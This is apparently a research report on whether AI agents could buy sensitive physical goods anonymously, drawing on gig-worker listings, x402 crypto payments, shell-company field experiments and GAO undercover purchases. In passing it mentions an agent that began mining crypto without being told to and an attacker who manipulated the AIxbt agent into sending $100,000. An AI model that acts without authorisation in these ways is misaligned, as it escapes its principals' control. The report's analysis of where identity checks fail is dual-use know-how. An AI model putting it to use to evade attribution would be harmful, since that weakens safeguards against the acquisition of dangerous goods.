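Requesters caused most of these failures, and more capable agents would probably organise the work better. An agent could also pay more or try several workers. The low fill rate is therefore weak evidence of a lasting barrier, but it shows that physical help was much less dependable in early 2026 than paid CAPTCHA solving had been in 2010, when a customer could expect a usable answer within seconds.

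A worker can also refuse. Rogers hesitated when an agent offered him $110 to take flowers and marketing material to Anthropic's office, and the agent sent him ten messages in 24 hours. But the February data give little reason to rely on workers' caution. The median listing received 29 applications, while a listing for mass account creation received 87, the request for help with one-time passcodes received 79, and the offer for verified financial accounts received 35. Some applicants might have backed out once they learned more, and the pay may have attracted others who had not read the listing closely.

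A worker's judgement helps even less when the task looks innocent. A worker who collects a parcel sees an address and a box, and may not know what is inside or who ordered it. Parcel-forwarding schemes have long depended on workers not knowing these things.

Hired workers have hands, an address, a phone and an identity that a bank will accept, all of which an agent lacks. These may be enough to receive a laptop, but the workers are very unlikely to have the licence that a radiation source requires.

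Hiring someone also creates evidence. The platform may hold the listing, the applications and the payment record, and the worker's photographs may show a place and time. The worker can also tell investigators what the requester wanted. These records identify the worker much better than the requester. In February, the platform's own data labelled 300 of the 303 posters as human, including all 99 who had posted programmatically, and one account used three different names. As JURIST notes, an agent on the site usually works for a company or developer. Investigators might still trace the API key or the payment to that principal, although payment in a stablecoin could make this harder.

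## Payment records on what cryptocurrency hides

Cryptocurrency lets people and programs send money over the internet without a bank. When someone buys physical goods with it, how well it hides the buyer's identity depends on who else involved in the purchase learns that identity.

### What a wallet changes

A crypto wallet is software that holds a private key, a secret number that authorises payments from an address. The address works like an account number. Anyone can create a key and address on an ordinary computer without giving a name. A transfer is valid if it is signed with the right key, whether a person or a program controls that key. The blockchain, a shared public ledger, records the transfer. An AI agent can therefore hold and spend money without needing a bank to hold it.

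Many agents use custodial wallets, in which a company keeps the keys for its customers. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (Marino and Juels, 2025) counts these companies among the points where governments can still exert control. Mao and colleagues describe some open-source software that instead gives the AI model direct control of the keys. No company then has to approve the agent's payments, though someone still has to run the computer the agent works on.

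A new wallet is also empty. *AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which a developer puts stablecoins into the wallet and the agent spends them without seeking approval for each purchase. The money still comes from a person or company, who may have left a record when they bought the stablecoins.

### Where identity returns in a physical purchase

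Before an agent can buy a $1,500 laptop with cryptocurrency, someone normally has to convert ordinary money into it, usually at an exchange. Exchanges in the United States and the European Union have to identify their customers, much as banks do, and they record the wallet address that received each withdrawal.

An agent that earned its own crypto would skip this step. Marino and Juels mention Alibaba researchers who found that an agent they were developing had started mining crypto (doing computing work in return for new coins) without being told to. But Andon Labs' shop and café both lost money under AI management, so earning $1,500 may be harder for an agent than spending it.

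The agent then has to find a seller that accepts crypto. Only 12% of North American merchants accept it at checkout, fewer than accept cash on delivery, according to a Merchant Risk Council figure in EMARKETER's *Cryptocurrency Trends & Statistics*. Those merchants often use a payment processor to convert the crypto into ordinary money. The processor can link the order to the crypto address that sent the payment, and may ask for the buyer's details.

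At most other shops, the buyer needs a way to pay that the shop already accepts. Visa's *Crypto card activity rebounds, expands globally* explains that a crypto card converts the holder's crypto at the point of sale, so the merchant receives an ordinary card payment. The buyer can then use far more shops, but must again go through a card issuer that has to know its customer. Some companies sell shops' gift cards for crypto. They vary in how much they ask about the buyer, but they generally keep a record of the sale, and the shop can see which gift card paid for which order.

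Finally, paying for the laptop in cryptocurrency does not remove the address from the parcel or the delivery from the carrier's records. Parcels have provided important evidence in darknet market cases.

But crypto could weaken the seller's own checks. Address matching and 3-D Secure rely on the card issuer's records, so neither applies when a buyer pays the merchant directly from a crypto wallet. Crypto payments also have no chargebacks, so a general retailer loses its main reason to screen customers. Crypto would not affect the licence check on a radiation source.

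### How agents pay with x402

So far, agents have mainly used crypto to buy online services, which need no delivery address. The most widely used system for this is x402, which the US crypto exchange Coinbase introduced in May 2025. It is named after "402 Payment Required", a code that the web's engineers reserved in 1997 for websites that charge for content.

An x402 payment takes a few seconds. An agent asks a website for, say, a weather forecast. The website replies with the 402 code, a price and an address to pay. The agent's wallet signs an authorisation for that amount, and the agent resends its request with the authorisation attached. A third party called a facilitator checks the authorisation, submits the transfer to the blockchain and pays the network's fee. The website then supplies the forecast.

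Most x402 payments use Base, a blockchain that Coinbase developed. According to Base's *Pay for services with x402*, an agent with a funded wallet needs no account or earlier relationship with the seller. The seller sees a wallet address and a request, and a seller of weather forecasts has little reason to want more. A retailer could charge for a laptop this way, but would still need a delivery address.

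A newer system, the Machine Payments Protocol, comes from the payments company Stripe and Tempo, a blockchain built for payments. It works similarly but also lets an agent run a tab. Mao and colleagues explain that the agent sets money aside in escrow and signs vouchers against that money as it uses a service. Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up* reports that the protocol can settle payments in ordinary money as well as crypto.

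The boundary between crypto and card payments is becoming less clear. Visa, Mastercard, Stripe and Google belong to the foundation that launched in July 2026 to support x402, according to Grigera Naón. Their involvement could bring more identity checks into agents' crypto payments, or make stablecoins easier to spend in ordinary shops.

### How much agents spend, and on what

Chainalysis, a company that analyses blockchains, counted more than 138 million x402 payments on Base by the third quarter of 2026, up from about 1,500 in mid-2025. But Grigera Naón reports that more than 87% of them were for less than 10 cents. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found a mean payment of 5.5 cents over 30 days. The total for those 30 days, $639,049, would have covered only about 2,900 orders at $219, the average for Meta's shopping agent, Muse.

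Two other measurements cover more of x402's history. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examines 280 days of payments on Base. *Who's Actually Paying?* (Hodge, 2026) reports an analysis by the blockchain company TRM Labs that covers Base and two other blockchains.

| Source | Coverage | Payments | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visa, with the data company Artemis | May 2025 to April 2026, after removing identified wash and test activity | 109.6 million | $15.0 million |
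| Ling and colleagues | Base, September 2025 to June 2026 | 136.7 million | $44.1 million |
| Jin and colleagues | Base, 30 days to early August 2026 | 11.6 million | $0.6 million |
| Hodge | Base, Solana and Polygon, May 2025 to September 2026 | 198.9 million | $52.7 million |

These counts are hard to reconcile. Adding Jin and colleagues' month to Ling and colleagues' total gives 148 million payments on Base by early August, already more than Chainalysis reported for the third quarter. The analysts probably use different methods to identify x402 payments. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) points out that the web request leaves no trace on the blockchain, so an x402 payment looks like any other transfer of USDC, a dollar stablecoin, authorised in the same way.

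Much of the activity does not seem to be trade. Ling and colleagues classified 21.2% of the payments as fictitious, because a wallet had paid itself or the money had moved in a closed loop. These payments made up 54% of the total value. Three wallets together made 27 million payments to themselves, almost all in November 2025. Another 63.8% of payments went between addresses that appeared to be linked, for example because the same source had funded them.

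Inflating the figures is cheap because facilitators pay the network fees. Ling and colleagues estimate that reproducing all 136.7 million payments would cost about $356,000 in fees. They could not determine how much of the remaining activity was independent trade. The amount could be anywhere between about $188,000, which demonstrably reached a service listed in Coinbase's public catalogue, and $20.3 million, which was not provably fictitious.

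Even a real purchase may not come from an AI agent, since an ordinary script can also use x402. Hodge first removed self-payments, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers, which left $25.6 million in payments. Between 0.6% and 7.5% of that, or roughly $150,000 to $1.9 million over 16 months, appeared to come from agents. Both tests for agents assume that an agent's payments vary in size, so they would miss an agent that repeatedly bought one service at a fixed price.

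Agents seem to spend most of this money on computing and data. FintecDaily's *1.38 亿笔链上支付之后，AI Agent 到底在买什么？* (2026), a Chinese-language summary of Chainalysis's report, ranks AI model use as the largest category, followed by data and search. Hodge divides the merchants that TRM could identify into AI services, financial services, data and developer tools, and speculative tokens. Physical goods do not appear as a category.

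The share spent on goods is therefore probably very small, but may not be zero. Ling and colleagues found that $12.8 million went to recipients outside any linked group, and they could connect less than 2% of it to an advertised service. Some of the unnamed recipients might sell goods.

Visa expects the division to last, with cards used for consumer-sized purchases and stablecoins for tiny payments between programs. Visa has a commercial interest in this prediction, but the order sizes support it. A fixed card fee of 30 cents would be more than five times the mean x402 payment but would hardly matter on a $219 order. People who want an agent to buy ordinary goods already have a card that works, so crypto appeals mainly to buyers who lack one or don't want to use it.

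### Tracing a payment to a person

Blockchain tracing is possible because the ledger is public. Anyone can see that one address sent 1,500 USDC to another and when, but the ledger doesn't record who owns either address. Analysts group addresses that seem to have the same owner, then look for a transfer between that group and a business that checks its customers' identities. If the money for a laptop came from an exchange, investigators with the necessary legal powers can ask the exchange who withdrew it.

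Payment records can link cryptocurrency addresses to each other without revealing who owns them. Ling and colleagues found that one source had sent $40 or $50 to each of 337 wallets. The wallets made 31.6 million payments to a single address, which sent 98% of the money back to the source. This pattern is strong evidence of coordination, but the researchers could name the operator only because it had advertised the receiving address under its own web domain.

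Online shops can accidentally provide the missing name. *When the Cookie Meets the Blockchain* (Goldfeder, Kalodner and colleagues, 2018) examined 130 merchants that accepted Bitcoin. At least 53 leaked payment information to third parties, typically advertising and analytics companies whose code ran on the merchants' pages. If such a company knows roughly when a shopper paid and how much, it can search the public ledger for a matching payment. It can then link that payment to the shopper's browser cookie, and often to a name or email address from the same order.

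The researchers also showed that linking two purchases this way could reveal the shopper's other addresses and payments, even if the shopper had combined transactions with other people's to obscure them. The matching also works on old purchases if someone kept the data. The study showed that trackers could do this, but not how often they or the police do, and merchants' websites have changed since then. An agent that shops in its principal's browser would expose the principal in the same way. An agent running in a fresh browser on a rented server would leave less data behind but would still have to enter a delivery address.

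It is hard to measure how often tracing identifies the wrong person, because analysts rarely have an independent record of who owns an address. In *United States v. Sterlingov*, a money-laundering case, a senior Chainalysis investigator testified in 2023 that she knew of no scientific evidence for the accuracy of the company's tracing software, but the judge admitted the analysis in 2024. Investigators are therefore safer treating a trace as a lead to confirm with an exchange's records or a seized device than as proof by itself.

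Agents make some of the usual methods of tracing wallet ownership less reliable. A shared source of funds normally suggests that several wallets have the same owner, but a company that provides wallets for agents may fund many unrelated customers' wallets from one account. Ling and colleagues therefore describe such wallets as linked without claiming that one person controls them.

They also trained three models to classify 457,400 payers that belonged to no group. By majority vote, the models classified 87.8% as behaving like artificially generated traffic, with a margin of error of 0.1 percentage points. That margin covers random variation but not mistakes in the human labels used to train them. Ling and colleagues warn that people who label this data may rely on stereotypes, since genuine agents and artificial traffic behave alike in many ways.

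Public registries of agents could also help link an agent to its owner. Jin and colleagues counted 386,665 registered identities across 26 blockchains. But Hodge notes that declaring who owns an agent's address is voluntary, most participants don't do it, and the claims are unverified.

Privacy coins are cryptocurrencies that conceal the sender, the recipient or the amount on the ledger, which removes much of the evidence needed to trace a payment. But they are less useful for buying goods. Few merchants accept even mainstream cryptocurrencies, so the buyer will usually have to convert a privacy coin into something else, and whoever makes the exchange may keep a record. Paying with a privacy coin also doesn't make the parcel any harder to trace.

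### Rules on identity and frozen funds

Governments have mainly regulated the businesses around the blockchain. The Travel Rule requires exchanges and similar companies to send details identifying the payer and recipient with a transfer. It comes from the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, and each country writes its own version into law.

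The US version generally applies to transfers of $3,000 or more, so a $1,500 laptop payment would fall below the threshold. The EU's version, Regulation 2023/1113, has covered crypto transfers of any size since 30 December 2024, so even a transfer of a few euros between two exchanges carries the names of the sender and recipient.

Both versions work only if a business is involved. If an agent holds its own keys and pays a merchant directly, no exchange attaches a name to the payment. EU law partly addresses this by requiring an exchange to collect information when its customer sends crypto to a privately held wallet or receives it from one. For transfers above €1,000, the exchange must also assess whether that wallet belongs to its customer. These checks could show who funded an agent's wallet, but not what the agent later bought.

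The EU will tighten the rules again on 10 July 2027, when its new anti-money-laundering Regulation will stop exchanges from offering anonymous accounts or accounts that use privacy coins to obscure transactions. This will make privacy coins harder to convert in Europe, but people will still be able to hold them.

The GENIUS Act, the US stablecoin law passed in July 2025, takes effect by 18 January 2027. It treats approved stablecoin issuers as financial institutions that must identify their customers and report suspicious activity. Issuers must also be technically able to freeze or seize coins when a lawful order requires it. An issuer's customers are mainly those who buy coins from it or redeem them, so it may know nothing about an agent that received the coins from someone else.

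Some issuers can already freeze coins in wallets they do not control, because they wrote this power into the coin's software. Hodge found that 99.6% of the value paid through x402 had settled in USDC, so one company, its issuer Circle, could freeze nearly all the money that agents use there. Facilitators could also intervene by refusing to relay payments from suspicious addresses. The largest handled 63.5% of the payments that Ling and colleagues counted on Base.

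A freeze works only if someone identifies the wallet before it is empty. According to Grigera Naón, the typical new x402 wallet in late 2025 held its first deposit for 73 days before paying for anything, but a year later the median wait was 18 minutes. Most of these wallets were presumably used for ordinary small purchases, and nobody had a reason to freeze them. But an issuer that learns about a wallet from a court order or a fraud report will often be too late to stop the payment.

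Compliance software also has trouble with agents' payments. Hodge points out that these are too small to reach most value thresholds and too frequent for systems designed around human customers. A single laptop order, by contrast, looks like an ordinary purchase, with no unusual pattern to detect.

### Whether crypto gives agents new means of harm

Marino and Juels argue that giving AI access to cryptocurrency creates kinds of harm that access to ordinary money does not. Banks can block a payment, reverse it or identify the customer, but a blockchain has no central institution that can. They would treat the ability to use cryptocurrency as a dangerous capability in itself, because money can be exchanged for many other resources.

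Part of their argument concerns smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that can hold money and release it when set conditions are met. A collaborator could help an agent without trusting it, because the program would guarantee payment. For physical goods, the contract would still need an outside source to confirm that a parcel had arrived. Marketplaces such as RentAHuman already hold workers' pay in escrow, so the main difference is that with a smart contract, no company could remove the job or return the money.

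The incidents that Marino and Juels cite are better evidence that agents handle crypto badly than that agents can buy goods with it. An agent called Lobstar Wilde meant to tip someone $100 but sent tokens worth $450,000. An attacker got another agent, AIxbt, to send $100,000 worth of crypto. Neither case involved a purchase, but both show how much an agent can lose when nobody can reverse its mistakes.

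The main reply is that a buyer of physical goods still has to deal with identifiable people and businesses when converting money and receiving the parcel. Marino and Juels accept that governments can exert control when money is converted and through stablecoin issuers. They respond that some exchanges and issuers have weak checks, and that wider use of stablecoins could remove the need to convert.

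This response is convincing for digital services. An agent with a funded wallet can already buy data and AI computing through x402 without opening an account, so a failed KYC check elsewhere may not stop it from getting them. It is less convincing for physical goods while only about one merchant in eight accepts crypto. That could change fairly quickly if large payment processors make acceptance automatic. EMARKETER reports that a deal between the processor Stripe and the exchange Crypto.com expanded the range of crypto shoppers can use at checkout.

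If shops widely accepted stablecoins, the delivery address would become the main remaining link to the buyer of an ordinary product. Investigators could use it only after learning that the purchase mattered, and it would lead them to the buyer only if the parcel's recipient was the buyer or knew the buyer's identity.

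## Field experiments on forming a company without proving who owns it

Many suppliers of laboratory equipment, chemicals and industrial parts sell only to businesses. They may ask a new customer for a company registration number, a tax number or the address of its premises, or require a trade account before it can order. An AI agent buying such goods therefore needs to act for someone who has a company. If that person can get a company without saying who they are, the supplier's records may identify only the company, not the person behind it.

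A shell company does no real business. Most shell companies have lawful uses, such as holding property, but they can also open bank accounts, sign contracts and own goods without their owners' names appearing anywhere. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) therefore expects countries to make sure the authorities can find each company's beneficial owner.

### Thousands of emails to company sellers

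*Global Shell Games* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2012) is the largest test of whether someone can form a company without proving who owns it. The three political scientists emailed corporate service providers, the firms that set up companies for customers, and asked to buy a company. Many countries, including the United States, did not license these firms, so there was no official list. The researchers searched Google and found 3,773 firms, almost half of them American. They sent 7,466 emails to firms in 182 countries.

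Each email came from one of 21 invented consultants who wanted to form a company to limit their liability, reduce their taxes and keep their business confidential. The consultant asked what it would cost and which identity documents the firm needed. If a firm didn't answer within about a week, the researchers wrote again, and if it answered without mentioning documents, they asked about them specifically.

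Two people classified each reply, and a senior researcher settled disagreements. A reply met the international standard if the firm required a certified copy of a government photo document, usually a passport. It partly met the standard if the firm required weaker identification, such as an uncertified copy. It failed if the firm would supply a company without requiring any identity documents.

### What the firms asked for

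Of the firms' replies, 22% did not meet the standard at all and 26% met it only partially. The remaining 52% either asked for certified documents or turned the customer away. A later paper by Findley, Gullo and colleagues (2022), *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?*, reports that 747 of the 2,781 replies were refusals and 616 were offers with no identification required. Excluding refusals, 30% of the replies offered a company without requiring identification.

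The researchers also calculated a "Dodgy Shopping Count", the average number of firms a customer would have to approach to get an offer with no identity check. It is one divided by the share of all emails, answered or not, that produced such an offer. That share was 8.4% in the international sample and 9.2% in a separate US sample, giving counts of 12 and 11. If the answers are independent, a customer who wrote to 30 randomly chosen firms in the international sample would have a 93% chance of getting at least one such offer (1 − 0.916³⁰). A person could write 30 emails in an afternoon, and an agent could do it with almost no work.

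About half the emails in the international sample and 77% in the US sample got no reply. Most of this silence had nothing to do with risk. When Findley and colleagues sent the silent firms a note asking only whether they were still in business and taking customers, more than 90% ignored that too. The silence is therefore little evidence that firms screen out suspicious customers more often than their replies suggest.

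The researchers received offers to form companies but didn't buy any, because signing the papers under a false name would have been a crime. Some firms might have asked for a passport once the customer tried to pay, so the share that would have sold a company without checking identity may be somewhat lower.

### Rich countries did worse than tax havens

Firms in tax havens were much stricter than those in rich countries, despite the havens' reputation for selling secrecy. A customer would have had to approach about 25 firms in tax havens to get an offer with no identity check, compared with 12 in developing countries and about 8 in rich ones. No firm in Jersey, the Cayman Islands or the Bahamas made such an offer. Among countries that received at least 25 emails, only Kenya had firms that were less strict than incorporation services in the United States.

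The US figures look even worse when firms that refused or didn't reply are excluded. Of the 336 US replies that offered a company, 274 (82%) required no identification and only ten asked for certified documents. American law firms did considerably better than specialist incorporation services, mostly because they seldom replied.

Regulation probably explains part of this. For years, the FATF and its richer members pressed tax havens to control the firms that sell companies, while the United States largely didn't regulate its own. Findley and colleagues compared the written rules of various jurisdictions in 2010 with how firms there behaved, and found that firms tended to comply better where the rules were stricter. They call the relationship relatively strong, but it accounts for only 17% of the variation between jurisdictions. Firms also differ in their experience with foreign customers.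 A provider in the Cayman Islands depends on them and has a routine for handling their passports, whereas one in Ohio may rarely see a foreign customer.

The results from poor countries show that firms there can collect identity documents, so the cost of doing so can't be why firms in rich countries fail to.

### Customers who sounded dangerous

Sharman had already tried this on a smaller scale, approaching 54 providers in 22 countries and then trying to open bank accounts for the companies (*Shopping for Anonymous Shell Companies*, 2010). His article on the political science site Good Authority, *For research, we pretended to be crooks and terrorists*, contrasts a firm in Belize that asked for identification with one in Delaware that didn't.

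Two cases like these are hard to interpret. The Delaware firm might have been unusually careless, or it might have found this particular customer reassuring. *Global Shell Games* addressed the second problem by randomly choosing which version of the email each firm received. On average, the firms that got an alarming email were therefore like those that got an ordinary one, so any difference in their answers beyond chance came from the email.

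The ordinary email came from a consultant in a rich country with little corruption, such as Norway or New Zealand. The corruption version came from someone who advised on government purchasing in a country with a reputation for corruption, such as Uzbekistan. In the terrorism version, the writer was a citizen of Lebanon, Pakistan, Palestine or Yemen who worked in Saudi Arabia for Muslim charities. Other versions mentioned the FATF's rule, possible penalties or an extra payment for confidentiality.

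| Email version | International: offer with no ID | International: no reply | US: offer with no ID | US: no reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary customer | 8.7% | 44.9% | 11.1% | 72.6% |
| Corruption risk | 8.9% | 53.6% | 10.1% | 78.2% |
| Terrorism risk | 5.4% | 58.1% | 5.7% | 82.2% |
| FATF rule mentioned | 9.0% | 48.6% | 9.8% | 76.0% |
| FATF penalties mentioned | 7.6% | 49.6% | not sent | not sent |
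| US tax authority mentioned | not sent | not sent | 7.6% | 79.9% |
| Extra payment offered | 6.0% | 49.9% | not sent | not sent |

The percentages are shares of all the emails sent in each version.

Emails that suggested a link to terrorism reduced offers to form a company without an identity check by more than a third internationally and by almost half in the United States. But 55 of the 982 terrorism emails still received such an offer. One firm told one of these customers that it could register the company anonymously "for an extra $25".

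The suggestion of corruption made almost no difference to these offers, but with a margin of error of about three percentage points, the experiment could have missed a modest effect. More firms did not reply, and the share asking for certified documents fell from 18.9% to 15.2%, although the rules call for more scrutiny of such customers. Findley, Nielson and Sharman suggest in their 2014 book, also titled *Global Shell Games*, that careful firms drop out when a customer looks risky, leaving the careless ones. If so, a risky customer who writes to enough firms would end up dealing with a careless one.

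Offering extra money also reduced requests for certified documents, to 14.2%. The 2012 paper concludes that many providers "can be bribed". That seems too strong, because offers to form a company without identification also fell, though not by a statistically significant amount. Reminding firms of the FATF's rule had no clear effect. Mentioning the Internal Revenue Service, the US tax authority, reduced offers with no identity check, perhaps because American firms expect to hear from it.

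Randomisation shows that the wording of an email changed the answers, but not which words were responsible. The terrorism version changed the writer's name, nationality, home and clients together, so some firms may have been reacting to a Muslim name instead of the risk of terrorist financing. Randomisation does not support the comparison between rich countries and tax havens, because firms cannot be assigned to countries at random.

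### The same test ten years later

The researchers repeated the experiment in 2020 and 2021 with about 5,400 emails. Offers to form a company without identification rose from 8.7% of emails to 10%, and requests for certified documents fell from 9.7% to 5.6%. Refusals rose from 10.5% to 14.5%, so some firms had become more cautious about such customers. Findley and colleagues treat the comparison as tentative because both the list of firms and the industry had changed. Still, the results provide no evidence that a decade of new ownership rules had made anonymous companies harder to get.

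They suggest one reason is that many governments setting up public registers of beneficial owners accepted whatever companies told them. The UK's register included a Mr Jesus Christ who lived in "Heaven". A plausible false name would not warn readers the way that absurd entry does.

### Asking banks for an account

A buyer needs a company that can pay, so the same researchers next tested banks. For *Banking bad?* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2024), they formed real companies and asked the world's internationally connected banks for accounts. According to their data summary, *Replication Data for: Banking Bad?*, the study involved a dozen companies, 5,000 banks and more than 15,000 emails.

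This time the researchers gave no false information, since lying to a bank in writing can be fraud. Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2021), in *Behavioral Institutionalism*, an earlier draft, explain that the emails used researchers' real names and described real consulting work. They varied the risk by changing the country in which the company was registered. Australia and New Zealand served as the low-risk baseline, and the alternatives included the British Virgin Islands, Bangladesh and Pakistan. Some emails also said that the owner would not disclose his identity. (Forming a company was not equally easy everywhere. After two years, the one in Pakistan still wasn't finished.)

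Banks answered 22.7% of the emails. Their behaviour varied little with the risk, except mainly that they refused more often when the company was linked to Pakistan or the owner wanted secrecy. They seemed to accept or reject customers rather than ask riskier ones for more proof. The size of the business didn't affect their behaviour either, though some emails described sixty times as much revenue as others. Findley and colleagues had asked 116 scholars to predict the results, and the scholars expected much larger differences.

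Findley and colleagues say in their summary for the journal that the rules "don't work", but in the abstract of their data record they say that banks were "moderately responsive" to risk and that the effects were small. The second description fits the results better, because banks did turn away more of the most obviously risky customers. The researchers' explanation is that large organisations handle applications with routines that don't adapt much to the applicant.

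About a third of the banks' requests for identity documents did not specify that the documents had to be the owner's, a less prominent finding that may matter more for an agent's principal. The researchers' assistants were writing on behalf of an owner, so a bank that accepted an assistant's passport would have identified the wrong person.

Companies often have a nominee director, who lends their name to the role and may know nothing about the business. In 2009, Thai forces seized a plane carrying 35 tons of North Korean weapons, and investigators traced the company that had hired it to Lu Zhang, a director in New Zealand. Findley and colleagues recount that she worked at a Burger King and had no idea what the company did. A company-formation firm paid her $15 for each paper she signed. A court convicted her of giving false addresses, but nobody had found the people behind the shipment by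 the time their book came out.

The banks, like the company sellers, were only answering an enquiry, so the experiment shows what they said they would require, but not how often their staff would have rejected the documents submitted or closed the account after a few odd payments.

### Ownership rules in late 2026

Both experiments ended before the largest recent rule changes, which went in opposite directions in the United States and the United Kingdom.

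From January 2024, the US Corporate Transparency Act required most small companies to report their beneficial owners to FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crime unit. An interim rule exempted domestic companies in March 2025 (Haynes Boone, *FinCEN finalizes rule limiting ownership reporting requirements to foreign filers*, 2026). FinCEN made the exemption permanent in a rule that took effect on 14 August 2026 (Bisanz, Resnikoff and colleagues, *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons*). Only foreign companies registered to do business in the United States still have to report, and only about their foreign owners. FinCEN will also delete what US persons have already reported.

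The U.S. Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026) presents the change as relief for millions of law-abiding businesses that does not compromise national security. Suppliers lose little, because the database was never public. The change mainly hinders attribution, because an investigator who traces an order to an American shell company can no longer look up its owner in a federal register. The investigator has to rely on whatever the company's bank or the firm that formed it collected, and in the 2012 experiment most US firms willing to form a company asked for no identification.

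Since 18 November 2025, the UK has required directors of a new company to verify their identities before it can be registered. People with significant control must verify theirs within 14 days of registration. Companies House's *Understanding identity verification for people with significant control (PSCs)* (2026) defines these as people who own or control a company, for example by holding more than 25% of its shares or having the power to appoint its directors. The definition can also cover someone who influences key decisions but has no formal stake.

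Existing companies had a year to meet the identity check requirements. By 11 November 2026, 88.1% had done so and another 11.4% were on a route towards compliance or enforcement, as Salvador (2026) reports in *Companies House starts targeted enforcement as identity checks reach 12 million appointments*. The checks have also led to over 75,000 corrections of personal data, according to Companies House's *Identity verification is making the UK's company register more trustworthy* (2026).

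The Insolvency Service's *Directors warned to verify identities with Companies House* (2026) announced its first three convictions in September, with fines of £80, £166 and £307. All three were named directors of ordinary-looking companies who had missed deadlines or let a colleague do so. Fines this small would not deter anyone planning a serious crime. The bar on registering new companies matters more because it applies before the company exists.

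The reform still has two gaps. First, directors and owners can verify through an authorised corporate service provider instead of directly with the government, so the reform relies partly on the same industry that performed badly in the experiment. The UK was among the weaker countries in 2012. Second, Companies House has postponed the next stage, according to Knights' *Companies House extends the deadline for compulsory ID checks*. Irwin Mitchell's *Identity verification* (2026) says the delay mainly affects people who file documents for companies.

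The European Union's anti-money-laundering Regulation, due in July 2027, covers both banks and firms that form companies for customers, and will require nominees to disclose whom they represent. This requirement more directly addresses the weakness exposed by the Lu Zhang case than an identity check does. She was a real person, so she might well have passed a passport check. But disclosure still depends on nominees telling the truth, and the bank experiment suggests that similar rules have had limited effect on what staff ask for.

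### From a registered company to a supplier's approval

After registering a company, a buyer still needs a way for it to pay, usually a bank account, and a supplier that will accept it as a customer before anything can be delivered. Different organisations make these decisions, and the experiments tested only what the company sellers and the banks asked for.

A registration number shows that a company exists, and a tax number shows that the tax authority has a record of it, but neither shows what the company does or whether the person placing the order has the right to act for it. Trade accounts and premises are harder to obtain quickly. A supplier may ask for references, look at past accounts or send a sales representative to visit, and a company formed last week has no accounts, no customers and perhaps no premises. The agent that opened wholesale accounts for the Stockholm café had premises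 it could point to.

A supplier's strictness probably depends on what it is worried about. A wholesaler that checks credit wants to avoid unpaid bills, and a rule against selling to consumers may exist only to simplify tax and returns. Such checks would exclude many casual buyers, but they would not show whether a solvent company needs the product or can handle it safely. A supplier with a legal duty to establish those things has more reason to look beyond the company's registration number.

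No experiment on the scale of *Global Shell Games* has tested this last step. The closest evidence comes from government investigators who set up fictitious firms to buy regulated goods and from prosecutions of people who used front companies to get around export controls.

The three decisions also share information. A bank and a supplier may both check the same company register, so a false owner listed there can mislead both. The UK reform is therefore more valuable than a single extra check, because a more accurate register improves every later check that uses it. Relying on the same register also makes a well-documented nominee more useful to a dishonest buyer, since each organisation that checks will find the same genuine person.

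### Whether automated formation services change this

Software made it easy to form companies long before AI agents could use a browser. In the 2012 experiment, one US provider told a customer to order through its website, saying this would take about ten minutes and cover everything the firm needed. Another asked only for the new company's name. Findley and colleagues also describe a small house in Cheyenne, Wyoming, that served as the address of 2,000 companies.

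The experiments probably apply to AI agents better than most evidence about people does. The researchers dealt with the firms entirely by email, and an AI model can easily write these emails and answer follow-up questions. A firm willing to supply a company to an invented Swedish consultant without requiring a passport has no obvious way of knowing that the consultant is software.

There is no well-documented example of an agent forming a company by itself and then getting a bank account for it. In the UK, an agent would now need a director who has verified their identity, even if the rest of the form is automated. In much of the United States, the form may not be an obstacle, but the bank still has to identify someone.

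Automation therefore seems likely to save the most effort on the part that was already easy and inexpensive. In 2012 a shell company cost between a few hundred and a few thousand dollars, and a determined person could find a careless seller in a day. Someone would still have to sign for the company. One American provider, turning down the customer with apparent links to terrorism, said that for a useful Florida company "you'd need someone here to put their name on it". The provider wanted at least $5,000 a month to arrange that, though Lu Zhang had done it for $15 a signature.

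## Undercover purchases from regulated suppliers

Findley and colleagues tested company sellers and banks only by sending them enquiries. Undercover investigators have gone further by ordering sensitive goods, paying for them and waiting for delivery. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, ran most of these tests.

### Military and dual-use goods

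Dual-use goods have both civilian and military uses. A gyro chip, for example, can stabilise an airliner or a guided missile. In *Military And Dual-Use Technology* (Kutz, 2009), a GAO director told Congress that investigators had spent about a year ordering such goods, and some purely military ones, for a fictitious company with invented staff.

The testimony describes 12 cases. The investigators bought goods in 10 of them, including a night-vision scope, a military vest and an engine computer for an F-16 fighter. In another case, a distributor lent them two military radios and offered one investigator a job selling more. In the remaining case, the seller quoted a price and confirmed that the sale would have gone through. Kutz mentions no seller that realized the company was a front before GAO revealed it.

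Most of these sellers broke no rules. US law restricted the export of the goods but not their sale within the country, so a domestic seller was "under no legal duty to perform any type of due diligence" on a buyer. The seller could be liable only if it knew, or had reason to know, that the buyer was acting for a foreign government or planned to export the goods. The purchases are therefore evidence of how sellers check buyers voluntarily, and of a gap in the law.

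In their voluntary checks, sellers mostly collected statements without testing them. Five sellers asked the buyer to state what the goods were for and accepted the answer. One of them trained its staff extensively in export rules and hired consultants, but had no procedure for validating a domestic customer. Another ran a public-records check on a person who didn't exist and found nothing suspicious.

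Two sellers advertised that they checked military identification, but one never asked for it and the other accepted a fictitious ID. The second seller noticed that the billing and delivery addresses differed, so it phoned the card company, learned that the card was valid, and shipped the goods. The call established that the seller would be paid, but not why the addresses differed.

The test changed little. A manufacturer stopped one distributor from selling its products, and another distributor said it would consider voluntary controls on online orders. Several others pointed out that the law did not require them to do more. GAO also mailed dummy versions of some goods abroad without US officials noticing, and concluded that the point of sale was the best place to stop illegal exports.

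These cases don't provide a failure rate, because Kutz lists what GAO obtained or could have obtained but not how many sellers refused. GAO also chose goods that it knew foreign buyers wanted. A dozen sellers of sensitive goods would supply a company that did no business, but the results don't show how typical those sellers were.

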